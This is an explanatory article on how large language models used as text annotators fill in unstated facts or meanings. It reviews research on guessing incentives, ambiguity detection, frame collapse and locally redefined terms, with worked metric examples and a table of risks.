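# Hallucinated assumptions in large language models used as annotators, and whether more context reduces them

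## What a hallucinated assumption is

Annotation means assigning a piece of text a label from a fixed set, such as marking a post as hostile or a news report as describing a bombing. Social scientists annotate speeches and articles to measure their content, online platforms annotate posts to decide which ones break the rules, and AI companies annotate text to build training data. Trained coders and paid crowd workers used to do this work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of it.

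A hallucinated assumption is a fact, meaning or intent that a language model adds when labeling a text, without indicating that the writer didn't state it. Texts often leave out information that the right label depends on. A careful coder would record that the text doesn't contain enough information to decide, but a model may fill in what is missing and label the text as if the writer had stated it.

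### How a model annotates

Annotation starts with a codebook, the written definitions and rules for when each label applies. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models re-code texts from 14 political science studies. Their codebooks illustrate the usual contents: a role for the annotator, the topic, a description of the data, the categories, the classification rules, the wording of the labels and an instruction to reason step by step. A program gives the model a prompt containing the codebook and one text at a time, and the model returns a label for each text. The labelling is zero-shot if the prompt has instructions but no worked examples. To check the results, researchers compare a sample with gold labels, which they treat as correct and which usually come from trained people.

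Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one label is rare. If 20 of 100 posts are hostile and a model flags 20 posts, 10 of them correctly, it misses the other 10 hostile posts but its accuracy is still 80%. For the label "hostile", precision (the share of flagged posts that are hostile) and recall (the share of hostile posts that the model flagged) are both 10/20, so F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.5. For "not hostile", precision and recall are both 70/80, so F1 is 0.875. Macro-F1 is the average of these two F1 scores, counting each label equally however common it is, which gives 0.69.

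Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Two annotators who each call 20% of posts hostile, at random, would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. For the same 100 posts, that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The correction matters in real data. Nakamura and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and handles several coders at once. In four studies with rare positive labels, their human coders agreed on more than 85% of texts, but alpha stayed below 0.45.

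AUROC measures how well a score, such as the model's stated confidence, separates wrong labels from right ones. Say a model gives two wrong labels, with 40% and 80% confidence, and three right ones, with 50%, 70% and 90%. The wrong label has the lower confidence in four of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right label, so AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether labels given 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

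### Ambiguous texts and underspecified ones

Suppose a health researcher collects posts about hospital visits and wants to know whether each concerns a public or a private hospital. The codebook's labels are *public*, *private* and *cannot tell*. One (invented) post reads: "Four hours at St Brendan's with my son's broken arm. Never again."

"Never again" is ambiguous because the parent may be swearing off the hospital or the trampoline. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) similarly treats a sentence as ambiguous if it has more than one distinct plausible interpretation without extra context, and gives "We reached the bank" as one example.

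The post also leaves a different kind of gap, because it doesn't say who runs St Brendan's. It is underspecified, meaning that a fact is missing, and no second meaning of a word in the post would supply it. Close rereading may give a reason to prefer one reading of an ambiguous sentence, but it can't reveal who owns the hospital.

The codebook can be at fault as well as the text. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) points out that "harmful" is ambiguous because it may mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. It adds that the boundary stays vague even after someone settles on emotional harm, just as no exact height makes a person tall. An annotator who applies such a label without a definition has to choose a meaning. Similarly, *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) notes that when a question has several valid answers, a model that gives any single one implicitly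 commits to one interpretation.

### A test in two parts

Now let the model label the post *public*. That label rests on a hallucinated assumption if both of these hold:

1. The input does not support the assumption. Neither the text nor the codebook states it or clearly implies it.
2. Another admissible completion of the input would change the label. A completion is an added fact, or a choice of reading, that fits everything the input does say.

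The post meets both conditions. It doesn't mention who runs the hospital, and adding the sentence "It's the private place on the ring road" would contradict nothing in the post but would change the label to *private*, so the right answer was *cannot tell*. The model may associate long waits with public hospitals, or its training data may have mentioned a real St Brendan's, but the test applies in either case.

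Without the second condition, far too many assumptions would count as hallucinated. For example, a model might also assume that the parent is the boy's mother. The post does not support that, but the hospital label is the same whether the writer is his mother or his father. If the codebook also asked for the writer's gender, the same assumption would be hallucinated. The test can therefore only be applied to a text together with a question about it.

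If the codebook asks for the reason for the visit, by contrast, *injury* is a legitimate inference, even though the post never says that the boy was there for treatment. His arm could have been in plaster for weeks and the family could have been visiting his grandmother, but no ordinary reader would take that from the post, so it is fair to call that completion inadmissible.

That judgement is the weakest part of the definition, and codebooks draw the line in different places. The annotation guidelines for contracts in *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, allow the label "entailment" only where "No assumptions beyond the premise are required" and rule out appeals to common business practice. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, told their models to use whatever the text states or clearly implies. *Injury* is acceptable under the looser rule but arguably not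 under the strict one. A count of hallucinated assumptions therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule the researchers applied. Some codebooks also tell coders to treat every unclear case as a "no", and a model that follows that instruction has made no assumption of its own.

A hallucinated assumption can be true. Wang and Song wrote short texts about people with celebrity names and left out the attributes they then asked for. One text described a Sheryl Crow only as enjoying long walks and growing vegetables. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the occupation as entertainment. The singer is an entertainer, but nothing in the text identifies its Sheryl Crow as the singer, so the valid label was the one for "cannot determine". On texts of this kind with celebrity names, the model gave a specific occupation, age bracket or country 359 times, and 354 of those labels were true of the celebrity. Nearly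 all of them would pass a check against an encyclopedia, but they lack what Wang and Song call evidential validity, which is support from the text itself. Two other current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave no such labels for those three attributes, though all three models sometimes inferred gender from a name.

### The dispute over the word

"Hallucinated assumption" is a descriptive name, not an established term, and papers on closely related problems use their own terms. Wang and Song call the celebrity case a "memory shortcut". Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, use "missing local definition" for cases where a contract or manual gives a familiar word a special meaning in a passage the model has not seen. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "ambiguity collapse" for a model's choice of a single meaning when a term has several legitimate ones. *Text-to-SQL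 Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) uses "silent choice" in its study of models that turn plain questions into database queries. These problems overlap but are not identical. A missing definition typically leads to an answer that is wrong given the full document, whereas a silent choice is correct on one interpretation of the request, so checks for wrong queries do not catch it.

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 studies in which people judged machine-written text for hallucinations. Five gave no definition. Most judged the output against the source text given to the model, seven judged it against outside knowledge, and for eleven the reviewers could not tell which standard applied. The choice matters here because the Sheryl Crow label is a hallucination when judged against the source text but correct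 when judged against outside knowledge. The term "hallucinated assumption" uses the source-text standard.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a stricter usage. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. Kim, Gal and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt, so "I don't know" never counts as one. They call an error a "confabulation" if it persists through every rewording of the question, and a "semantic illusion" if at least one rewording corrects it.

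Others would drop the word "hallucination" altogether. About 40% of researchers in an earlier survey, cited by Kim and colleagues, preferred "fabrication". "Confabulation" comes from clinical work on memory, where it describes patients who fill gaps with false accounts without intending to deceive. The blogger Scott Alexander prefers "shameless guesses" because, as *Worth Reading* (2026) summarises his argument, training rewards right answers and does not penalise wrong ones. One reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, objected that in basic training a model assigns a probability to every possible next word rather than picking an answer, and the penalty grows as the probability given to the actual word falls. The reader therefore found it unclear what leaving guesses unpenalised would mean at that stage.

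Most of these alternative terms imply a cause, which does not always fit annotation. "Confabulation" suggests a gap in memory, but GPT-5.6 Luna had the facts about Sheryl Crow right, and the missing information was missing from the text. "Guess" suggests that the model considered other possibilities, but we cannot tell this from a label alone.

### How good model annotators are

Models came into use as annotators because the early results were striking. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, tested ChatGPT zero-shot on 6,183 tweets and news articles. Its accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than that of crowd workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the price. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) also lists a study in which GPT-4 beat human annotators at labelling political tweets.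 Both results are now dated, and crowd workers were not a demanding standard for comparison.

Later work compared models with better coders. In the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, three doctoral students agreed with one another at an average alpha of 0.61 on the seven more reliable tasks. Twelve of the 13 models agreed with those students at between 0.47 and 0.64; the exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest. On the seven less reliable tasks, the students agreed with one another at only 0.28, and the same twelve models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The students had no training on the tasks and did not discuss hard cases, so this is not a comparison with an expert team. Agreement also does not rule out hallucinated assumptions, because a person and a model can fill the same gap in the same way. The evidence is less encouraging for specialised schemes. *Challenges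 in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a case study of evaluative language, recommends validating model labels afresh for each task.

In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with the expert staff of the Global Terrorism Database, who turn news reports into coded records of attacks. The experts first group documents that describe the same event, then read each group and fill in variables such as country, target, weapon and number of people killed. They sorted 500 documents into 371 groups. GPT-4o-mini, which compared documents in pairs after news digests were split up, reproduced 203 of those groups. It was more useful in the second step. The experts worked 25% faster with its suggestions on screen and accepted about 60% of them, ranging from 92% for the country to 40% for the exact location.

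Gu and colleagues trace many of the errors to missing or conflicting information. The variable "location" had no specified level of detail, so a model gave a region of Myanmar where the experts wanted the village. Reports also conflicted, with five people injured in an early one and at least eight in a later one. Under the codebook, an assassination by bomb counts as an assassination, but the model had not been given this rule and tended to code such attacks as bombings. When the researchers added definitions of the variables to the prompt, the model's answers matched the experts' more closely on six of them.

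The most telling result comes from the 726 values that experts had marked as not available in the documents, for which the prompt required the answer "NA". Claude Sonnet 4 answered "NA" for 193 of these and supplied a value for the other 533. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the eight models in the table, answered "NA" for 284, and Mixtral 8x7B did so for 24. Some of the supplied values may have come from a different event in the same news digest, which would make them misreadings rather than inventions, so 533 is an upper limit on Claude Sonnet 4's hallucinated assumptions in this set. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. The newer models that abstained reliably in Wang and Song's study were reading only a sentence or two about one person, where missing information is far easier to notice.

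## How a model settles on one reading

A model makes a hallucinated assumption when a text allows several readings and the model defaults to one, then labels the text as if the others did not exist. The assumption may concern the writer's tone, a fact the text omits, or the meaning of a word that the codebook has redefined. The data contains only the resulting label, with no record of the other readings or of the model's default.

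### Adding up the readings

Suppose the labels are *supports* and *opposes*, the topic is a new parking charge, and an (invented) post reads: "Another brilliant idea from the council." Call the post x, a possible label y and a possible reading a. The probability that a label is right is then

P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) P(a | x)

The overall chance that the label is right is the chance that it is right under each reading, multiplied by the probability of that reading and summed over all readings.

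Suppose the post is sincere with probability 0.55 and sarcastic with probability 0.45. If it is sincere, *supports* is right with probability 0.95. If it is sarcastic, *supports* is right with probability 0.05. The overall probability that *supports* is right is 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.545, which is little better than a coin toss. An annotator who considers only the more likely reading would overestimate this probability as 0.95.

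In this case both methods choose *supports*, so the mistake affects only the confidence. With more readings, the mistake can change the label. Suppose the post is sincere with probability 0.40, sarcastic with probability 0.30, and a mocking quotation of someone else with probability 0.30, and that *supports* is right with probability 0.05 under either of the last two readings. The total probability of *supports* is now 0.41, so *opposes* is the better label, although under the most likely single reading the label would still be *supports*.

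The same formula covers missing facts. For the post about St Brendan's, the readings are "public hospital" and "private hospital", and their weights come from what the model associates with long waits and saints' names. To produce the label *cannot tell*, the formula needs a further rule, such as "abstain unless one label reaches 75%". For the parking post, the summed figure of 54.5% would trigger this rule and the figure of 95% would not, so a model that commits to one reading early can give a label when it should abstain.

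The formula describes what a consistent annotator should believe, not what happens inside a model, whose label probabilities may blend several readings without listing any. But many prompts ask for reasoning before the label. Once the model has written "the author welcomes the charge", it predicts the label from a text that includes that sentence, and the other readings have little effect on the label. Running the prompt many times and counting the labels would recover the sum only if the model wrote down each reading in proportion to its probability.

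### Why models guess

Models tend to label an unclear text even when they could decline to. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this tendency to two stages of a model's development.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. It picks up regular patterns such as spelling, but when a fact follows no pattern, like a stranger's birthday, many answers are plausible and the model has no way to choose between them. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. This holds even if the training text has no errors and includes examples of "I don't know".

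Later stages of training reduce such errors, but the way developers score models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For the parking post, *supports* would earn 0.545 points on average and *cannot tell* would earn none. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so developers who select models by accuracy would choose o4-mini.

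Their remedy is to state the scoring in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention t points, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, for Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, which gives developers a reason to leave it out. When the prompt stated the scoring, a version of the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, stating the scoring did not make the models cautious enough. All four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

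These experiments concern facts that a model does not know, and nobody retrained a model to test whether the scoring causes the guessing. It is reasonable to infer that the account also applies to unclear texts, because the scoring treats "the text does not say" the same way as "I don't know".

The researcher's prompt can add to the pressure. If the codebook offers only *supports* and *opposes*, a model has no way to report that information is missing, even if it rates the two as equally likely. Kalai and colleagues also analyse multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain. Their example is an old kind of language model that chose each word from only the previous two. For "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", the model's input is "out of" both times, so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next and must be wrong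 at least half the time. A modern model labelling an isolated sentence has the same problem when the deciding word is elsewhere in the document. Adding *cannot tell* gives the model a way to abstain, but it may still guess. The models tested on terrorism reports often supplied a value where the prompt told them to write "NA".

### Where the default comes from

The incentive to guess explains why a model answers, but not why it prefers one reading to another. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from questions about Indian mutual funds, for which public price records and formal rules make it possible to compute the correct answer for every reading. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) use the term "frame collapse" for an answer that adopts one interpretation of an underspecified question without establishing or mentioning it. For example, a question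 about "the returns" of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund has two correct answers, because over the same three years the fund returned 14.72% a year to investors who bought it directly and 13.97% to those who bought it through a distributor.

Their first study gave ambiguous data to three older models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B. Each model answered 14 questions, each worded three ways, for 126 answers. When a lookup tool returned a single record with a vague field name and a figure that was not the one requested, 96 of the 126 answers were wrong. When the tool returned every candidate figure with a clear label, 7 were wrong. One vague record for equity funds had a field called "growth" that held the month's change in total assets. When asked for the net inflow (money paid in minus money taken out), GPT-4.1 presented that figure as the inflow, though it was about three times the true amount.

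The two conditions differ in two respects, since the labelled data also contained the right figure. A follow-up with three small models therefore kept the single record but made it accurate, with a field name that described what the figure measured and with the names of the plan and the fund or other entity it described. When the record concerned a different company, fund, plan or method, answers that put the user's label on the wrong figure fell from 42 to 10 of 54. When the record held a quantity closely related to the one requested, such as change in assets instead of net inflow, such answers fell only from 59 to 57 of 72, so the models mostly followed the question's wording despite the accurate record. Yadav and colleagues treat this split as exploratory, but it is a warning for anyone whose codebook asks for one thing and whose texts discuss something similar.

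GPT-6.1 Sol did much better with the vague records. It was wrong in 38 of 126 answers and flagged the problem or asked the user in the other 88. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also recent, but it was wrong in 99.

In the second study, eleven current models received clearly labelled figures for both the direct plan and the distributor's plan. Most models reported both, usually in the order of the table's columns. Of the 145 answers that showed both plans, 130 began with the plan in the first column, and swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs. This effect is mild, since the reader still saw both figures. Another question did not say whether an investor had paid in one lump sum or month by month. All 81 answers that did not mention this ambiguity assumed a lump sum, although the user had written "I have been investing" since 2021. Most of these answers came from five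 of the eleven models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out the ambiguity in every answer on which the study's two AI coders agreed.

The third study removed facts about the investor. Its models were agents that could call tools to look things up, and the researchers chose two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, because they had failed in trial runs. India withholds tax when a non-resident sells this kind of fund. When the profile left out the investor's residency, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the residency was missing. GPT-4.1 applied a capital-gains rule that India had replaced in July 2024, after the model's training data ended. In one set-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the investor's non-resident status in all 15 runs but still repeated a figure for residents in 14 of them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the decisive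 facts unprompted and answered correctly in all 20 of their runs.

Yadav and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge would catch these errors. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 162 answers from the vague-record condition without being told what the user had meant. When shown the data, it caught 23 of the 44 answers that had put the user's label on the wrong figure. With a dictionary explaining what each field measured, it caught 40. But even with the dictionary, it passed 42 of the 52 answers that relied on one reading of a vague question without stating it. Those answers matched the data and answered the question as worded. The judge also rejected 17 of 61 acceptable answers.

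Prevention also had a drawback. The researchers told a small open model to state what the question asked for and what each field measured before it answered. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 of 53, but its plainly correct answers also fell, from 11 to none, and it now asked the user a question 33 times.

These studies cover only question answering about one country's funds, and AI models did most of the coding. They were designed to show how the failures arise rather than how often, so the figure of 96 in 126 does not predict a rate for annotation. The sources of the default assumptions are more likely to apply to annotation. Like the prompts in these studies, an annotation prompt pairs a question with a single piece of evidence and implies that the evidence answers it. A model may also assume a default author, as it did a default investor, for instance by assuming that a post about "the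 president" with no stated location comes from the United States. A judge that checks only whether a text supports a label will probably pass any label that fits one reading of the text.

GPT-6.1 Sol avoided most errors by flagging the problem or asking about it. A model that must return one label from a fixed list can do neither, which makes errors harder to avoid in annotation. Annotation is also easier in one way, because a good codebook settles in advance many of the choices that the fund questions left open. The fund studies did not test whether the order of labels in a codebook affects a model's choice in the same way as the order of columns.

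### Whether models notice the other readings

A model may give only one reading because it missed the others, or it may leave out readings that it can recognise when asked. A prompt can draw out the missing readings only in the second case.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test. Its dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. About a third of the pairs have more than one correct label, and each of those labels comes with a rewrite that spells out the reading behind it. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each is married to someone else.

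GPT-4, then the newest model, produced readings and labels that crowd workers accepted for 32% of the ambiguous examples they checked, compared with about 90% for the dataset's own. It scored 63% on true-or-false statements about what a sentence could mean, where guessing gives 50%. It also contradicted itself on 76% of pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, that it could *only* mean the first, and that it could *only* mean the second.

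In another test, Liu and colleagues measured how well models predicted continuations of an ambiguous sentence, instead of asking questions about it. FLAN-T5, a small model that never wrote out an acceptable set of readings, did best. In 81% of cases, it predicted continuations of every true reading better than continuations of a false one, compared with about 33% by chance. A model's word probabilities can therefore cover readings that its answers leave out. The researchers could not run this test on GPT-4 because its interface did not supply the probabilities.

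Two years later, *Correct-Detect* (2025) reran part of AmbiEnt, 62 matched pairs of clear and ambiguous items, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and the results were no better. The models detected between 0% and 21% of the ambiguities, depending on the model and the prompt, and otherwise answered as if the task had a single right label.

The gap between recognising an ambiguity and acting on it is wider for open-ended questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a role with a different actress in each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, they typically did so in more than 95% of cases and asked a clarifying question in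 at most about 5%. They asked even fewer clarifying questions when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that look useful, so models learn not to express uncertainty in them.

The "knowing" half of Su and Cardie's title should be discounted somewhat, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that often says "ambiguous" will catch many ambiguous questions even if it can't distinguish them from clear ones. AUROC avoids this problem because it measures how well a model separates the two, regardless of how often it says "ambiguous". Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, asked three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters whether questions were ambiguous and found AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55 on two text datasets, which is close to chance. Their models were mostly smaller than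 Su and Cardie's, so the larger models may well be better at recognizing ambiguity.

Chen and colleagues also explain why having a model rephrase a question several times, then checking whether its answers change, can miss ambiguity. Rephrasing a question requires understanding it, so the new versions tend to keep only the reading the model chose. Sampling several answers to the original wording did hardly better than asking directly, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57 on the text datasets. Their method instead makes small mechanical edits that involve no interpretation, such as swapping in a synonym or changing "Who" to "Which person", and measures how far the answers diverge. Its AUROC averaged 0.61 to 0.64 across two text and two image datasets, which is better but still too weak to decide which texts a person should review.

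Newer models can do far better when the alternatives are clear-cut and the allowed answers include one for undecided cases. *Not What You Meant* (2026) used logic problems in which negated statements depend on one another in a circle, so the answer can depend on the formal meaning given to "not". The prompt for one set of 120 problems did not say which meaning applied. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave a definite answer when the relevant meanings led to the same result, and returned "cannot be determined" when they led to different results. This is how an annotator should treat an underspecified text. The open models in the same test followed no single pattern.

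*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, reports that models often chose a single referent where several were possible. In one item, a speaker announces a long backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man", which could be an invitation to tell it or a request to leave it out. Gemini's answer mentioned the alternative sense of "drop" but ruled it out, while the ideal answer left both open. Merely prompting for alternatives would not have solved this problem, since the answer already included one.

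Many codebooks ask about intent, and the form of the request appears to matter a great deal for such questions. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 unclear social situations in March 2025. One prompt described a date who laughed all evening and left without mentioning another meeting, and asked what that meant. Only 9 of the 72 responses kept the uncertainty. The other 63 used hedges such as "maybe" but still favoured one account. The standard was strict, because advice that made sense only on one reading also counted as settling the matter. One author did all the coding.

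In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked for several explanations from the start and got a different result. Eight open-weight models mostly presented the explanations as possibilities, and under 5% of the explanations expressed high certainty. The models became more certain as the simulated user kept asking about the same event and finally requested a clearer answer, without adding any evidence. The final request alone did not explain the increase, because the models responded with less certainty when it came without the earlier conversation. An annotation prompt that requires one label is much more like the request for a clearer answer than the request for several explanations.

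### What a single reading costs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for what happens when a model settles the meaning of a contested word such as "toxic" or "qualified". One unsupported label is a small error, but they are concerned with the effects of models doing this routinely. They sort the risks into three levels: the process of interpretation, the output that people act on, and the wider ecosystem of shared language.

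| Level | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop weighing the readings themselves |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | People lose practice at interpreting hard cases |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | Power over meaning moves from accountable people to those who build and deploy models |
| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Other readings, and cases that fit no label, drop out of view |
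| Output | Normative smuggling | The model's value judgement replaces the user's and passes for a neutral finding |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | An early choice of meaning becomes the default for later work |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Many systems settle the same word in the same way |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups use one word in different senses unawares, or lose a loose term that let them cooperate |
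| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People grow less able to leave a question open |

This paper maps the harms conceptually and gives examples, but doesn't measure how often each occurs. Its authors accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. For annotation, the most immediate risk is what they call the loss of residuals, the second half of epistemic narrowing. In qualitative research, coders may set awkward passages aside in a "miscellaneous" pile and later revise the categories to accommodate them. A model that gives every passage a regular label leaves nothing in that pile, so researchers lose the evidence that the categories need work. If other researchers reuse the labels as ground truth, lock-in follows because the model's interpretation of "toxic" is then part of the data.

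A common quality check is to run several models and trust the labels they agree on. Monoculture undermines this check, since the models may agree only because they share a default. Disagreement is more informative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and sends the case to people when the verdicts differ. Chen and colleagues' point about rephrasing applies here too. If a model writes the paraphrases and they all carry the same reading of the policy, a borderline case will look clear.

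### People also pick one reading

Human coders also fill gaps, and a codebook with two labels forces them to, just as it forces a model. Liu and colleagues had nine crowd workers each give a single label to the ambiguous pairs in AmbiEnt, and their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.12. When the workers labelled rewrites that spelled out each reading, kappa rose to 0.67. Much of what looked like disagreement or carelessness came from workers interpreting the same pair differently.

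The same workers could see the other readings when someone pointed them out. On average, 93.7% of them accepted every true reading of a sentence. They also accepted 46.7% of the false readings mixed in as a check, but they still separated true from false much better than chance.

So one person's label can hide an assumption as easily as a model's can. Several people can reveal the assumption by disagreeing. In the John and Anna example, five workers chose "neither" and four chose "contradicts", and that split is a rough estimate of the weights in the formula. Nine runs of one model may all return the same label, either because the text is clear or because the model has a strong default. Projects that employ only one coder or keep only the majority label lose the information that human disagreement provides.

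Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three other reasons to treat models differently. Models are cheap and always available, so one tendency affects a vast number of decisions. They tentatively suggest that people may also be more inclined to treat a model's polished answer as final. And institutions such as courts settle meanings through procedures that record reasons and allow appeals. The first reason applies fully to annotation, where one model with one default can label an entire corpus. The third is weaker for annotation, because anonymous crowd workers paid by the item don't usually give reasons or hear appeals either.

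## Assumptions about what a word means

An annotator can often see that a text is unclear or leaves something out, as with the parking post or the hospital with no stated owner. Other passages look complete because every word is familiar and the sentence makes sense, but one word has a special meaning that the writer gave elsewhere. Wu and Xiao give the example of "tank", which video-game players use for a teammate who absorbs attacks to shield the others. A model that sees only the passage will probably use the everyday meaning.

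Wu and Xiao take their main example from a distribution agreement. One clause obliges the distributor to notify the manufacturer of unauthorized use of "the Trademarks", which the contract defines as only the names listed in Exhibit A, an attachment. The duty therefore does not cover another company's use of a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, though the clause seems to require a report when read alone. GPT-5.6 Terra got this question wrong when given only the clause and right when also given the definition.

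Wu and Xiao explain such errors through common ground, the knowledge that a writer expects readers to share. The clause's drafters expected readers to have the definitions, so they had no reason to repeat them. A model has learned how the word is generally used, but not how the contract defines it.

The capital T is still a clue, because contracts usually capitalize the terms they define. A careful coder who saw only the clause could infer that a definition exists, though not what it is, and choose *cannot tell*. A lower-case "tank" in a forum post offers no such clue. The label is still wrong in that case, but it is debatable whether the model has made a hallucinated assumption or has fairly read a misleading excerpt.

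### Which words cause errors

Wu and Xiao tested models on four sets of multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on local definitions. The first set uses synthetic vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Wu and Xiao decided in advance whether each term would be a common word with a new meaning, an invented word, or a word in its usual sense. The other three sets draw on CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts; the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities; and the documentation of a decentralized cryptocurrency exchange. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Flash (replaced by V4.1 Flash in later runs) answered questions with and without the definitions, though not every model answered every set.

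The table shows the results for the synthetic vocabularies without definitions. The error rates and AUROCs come from 456 questions, and the two columns on repeated answers come from a set of 761.

| Type of word | Errors, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Errors, GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek errors repeated in all ten samples | DeepSeek errors left after a majority vote | AUROC of DeepSeek's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
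| Redefined common word | 44.2% | 36.5% | 74 of 168 | 110 of 168 | 0.46 |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% | 12 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 0.72 |
| Word in its usual sense | 14.8% | 4.2% | 7 of 21 | 9 of 21 | 0.64 |

Both models made the most errors on redefined common words. Invented words are rarer but caused fewer errors, so rarity can't explain this. A more likely explanation is that the model has to infer an invented word's meaning from context, but can assume that a familiar word has its usual meaning. The error rates depend on the questions. In the larger set, DeepSeek incorrectly answered 36% of the questions about redefined words.

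The results from real sources are less clear. Without definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra got an estimated 13.2% of 6,529 contract questions wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash missed 34.3% of the Reddit questions about glossary terms and 23.5% of those about other words from the same communities. For GPT-6 Astra, the two rates were almost equal, at 14.8% and 14.3%, so special meanings may account for few of its Reddit errors.

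The answer keys are the study's main weakness, because models drafted most of the questions and their keys. Two models then checked 20 questions from each set against the sources. Both supported the key for 18 of the synthetic questions and 13 of the contract questions, but for only 5 of the exchange questions and 3 of the Reddit questions. One author reviewed 27 of these 80 questions, mostly those where the checkers had disagreed, and found 14 invalid or unsupported by the source. Removing those 14 barely changed the rankings of errors, but nobody has reviewed most of the other keys. Wu and Xiao therefore treat the Reddit and exchange results as exploratory. The questions also had four options and no way to abstain.

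### Errors that repeat

Wu and Xiao call an error stable if the model gives the same wrong answer every time they ask. DeepSeek V4 Flash first answered the 761 synthetic questions with as little randomness as possible, then answered each one ten more times with more randomness. Its first answer was wrong on 229 questions. On 93 of these (41%), all ten further answers repeated the mistake. A majority vote of the ten was wrong on 142 of the 229.

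The vote may have corrected fewer errors than that suggests. On 61 of the 229 questions, all ten later answers were right. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because an answer the model is very likely to give should normally have come up the first time too. Something besides randomness may have differed between the two runs.

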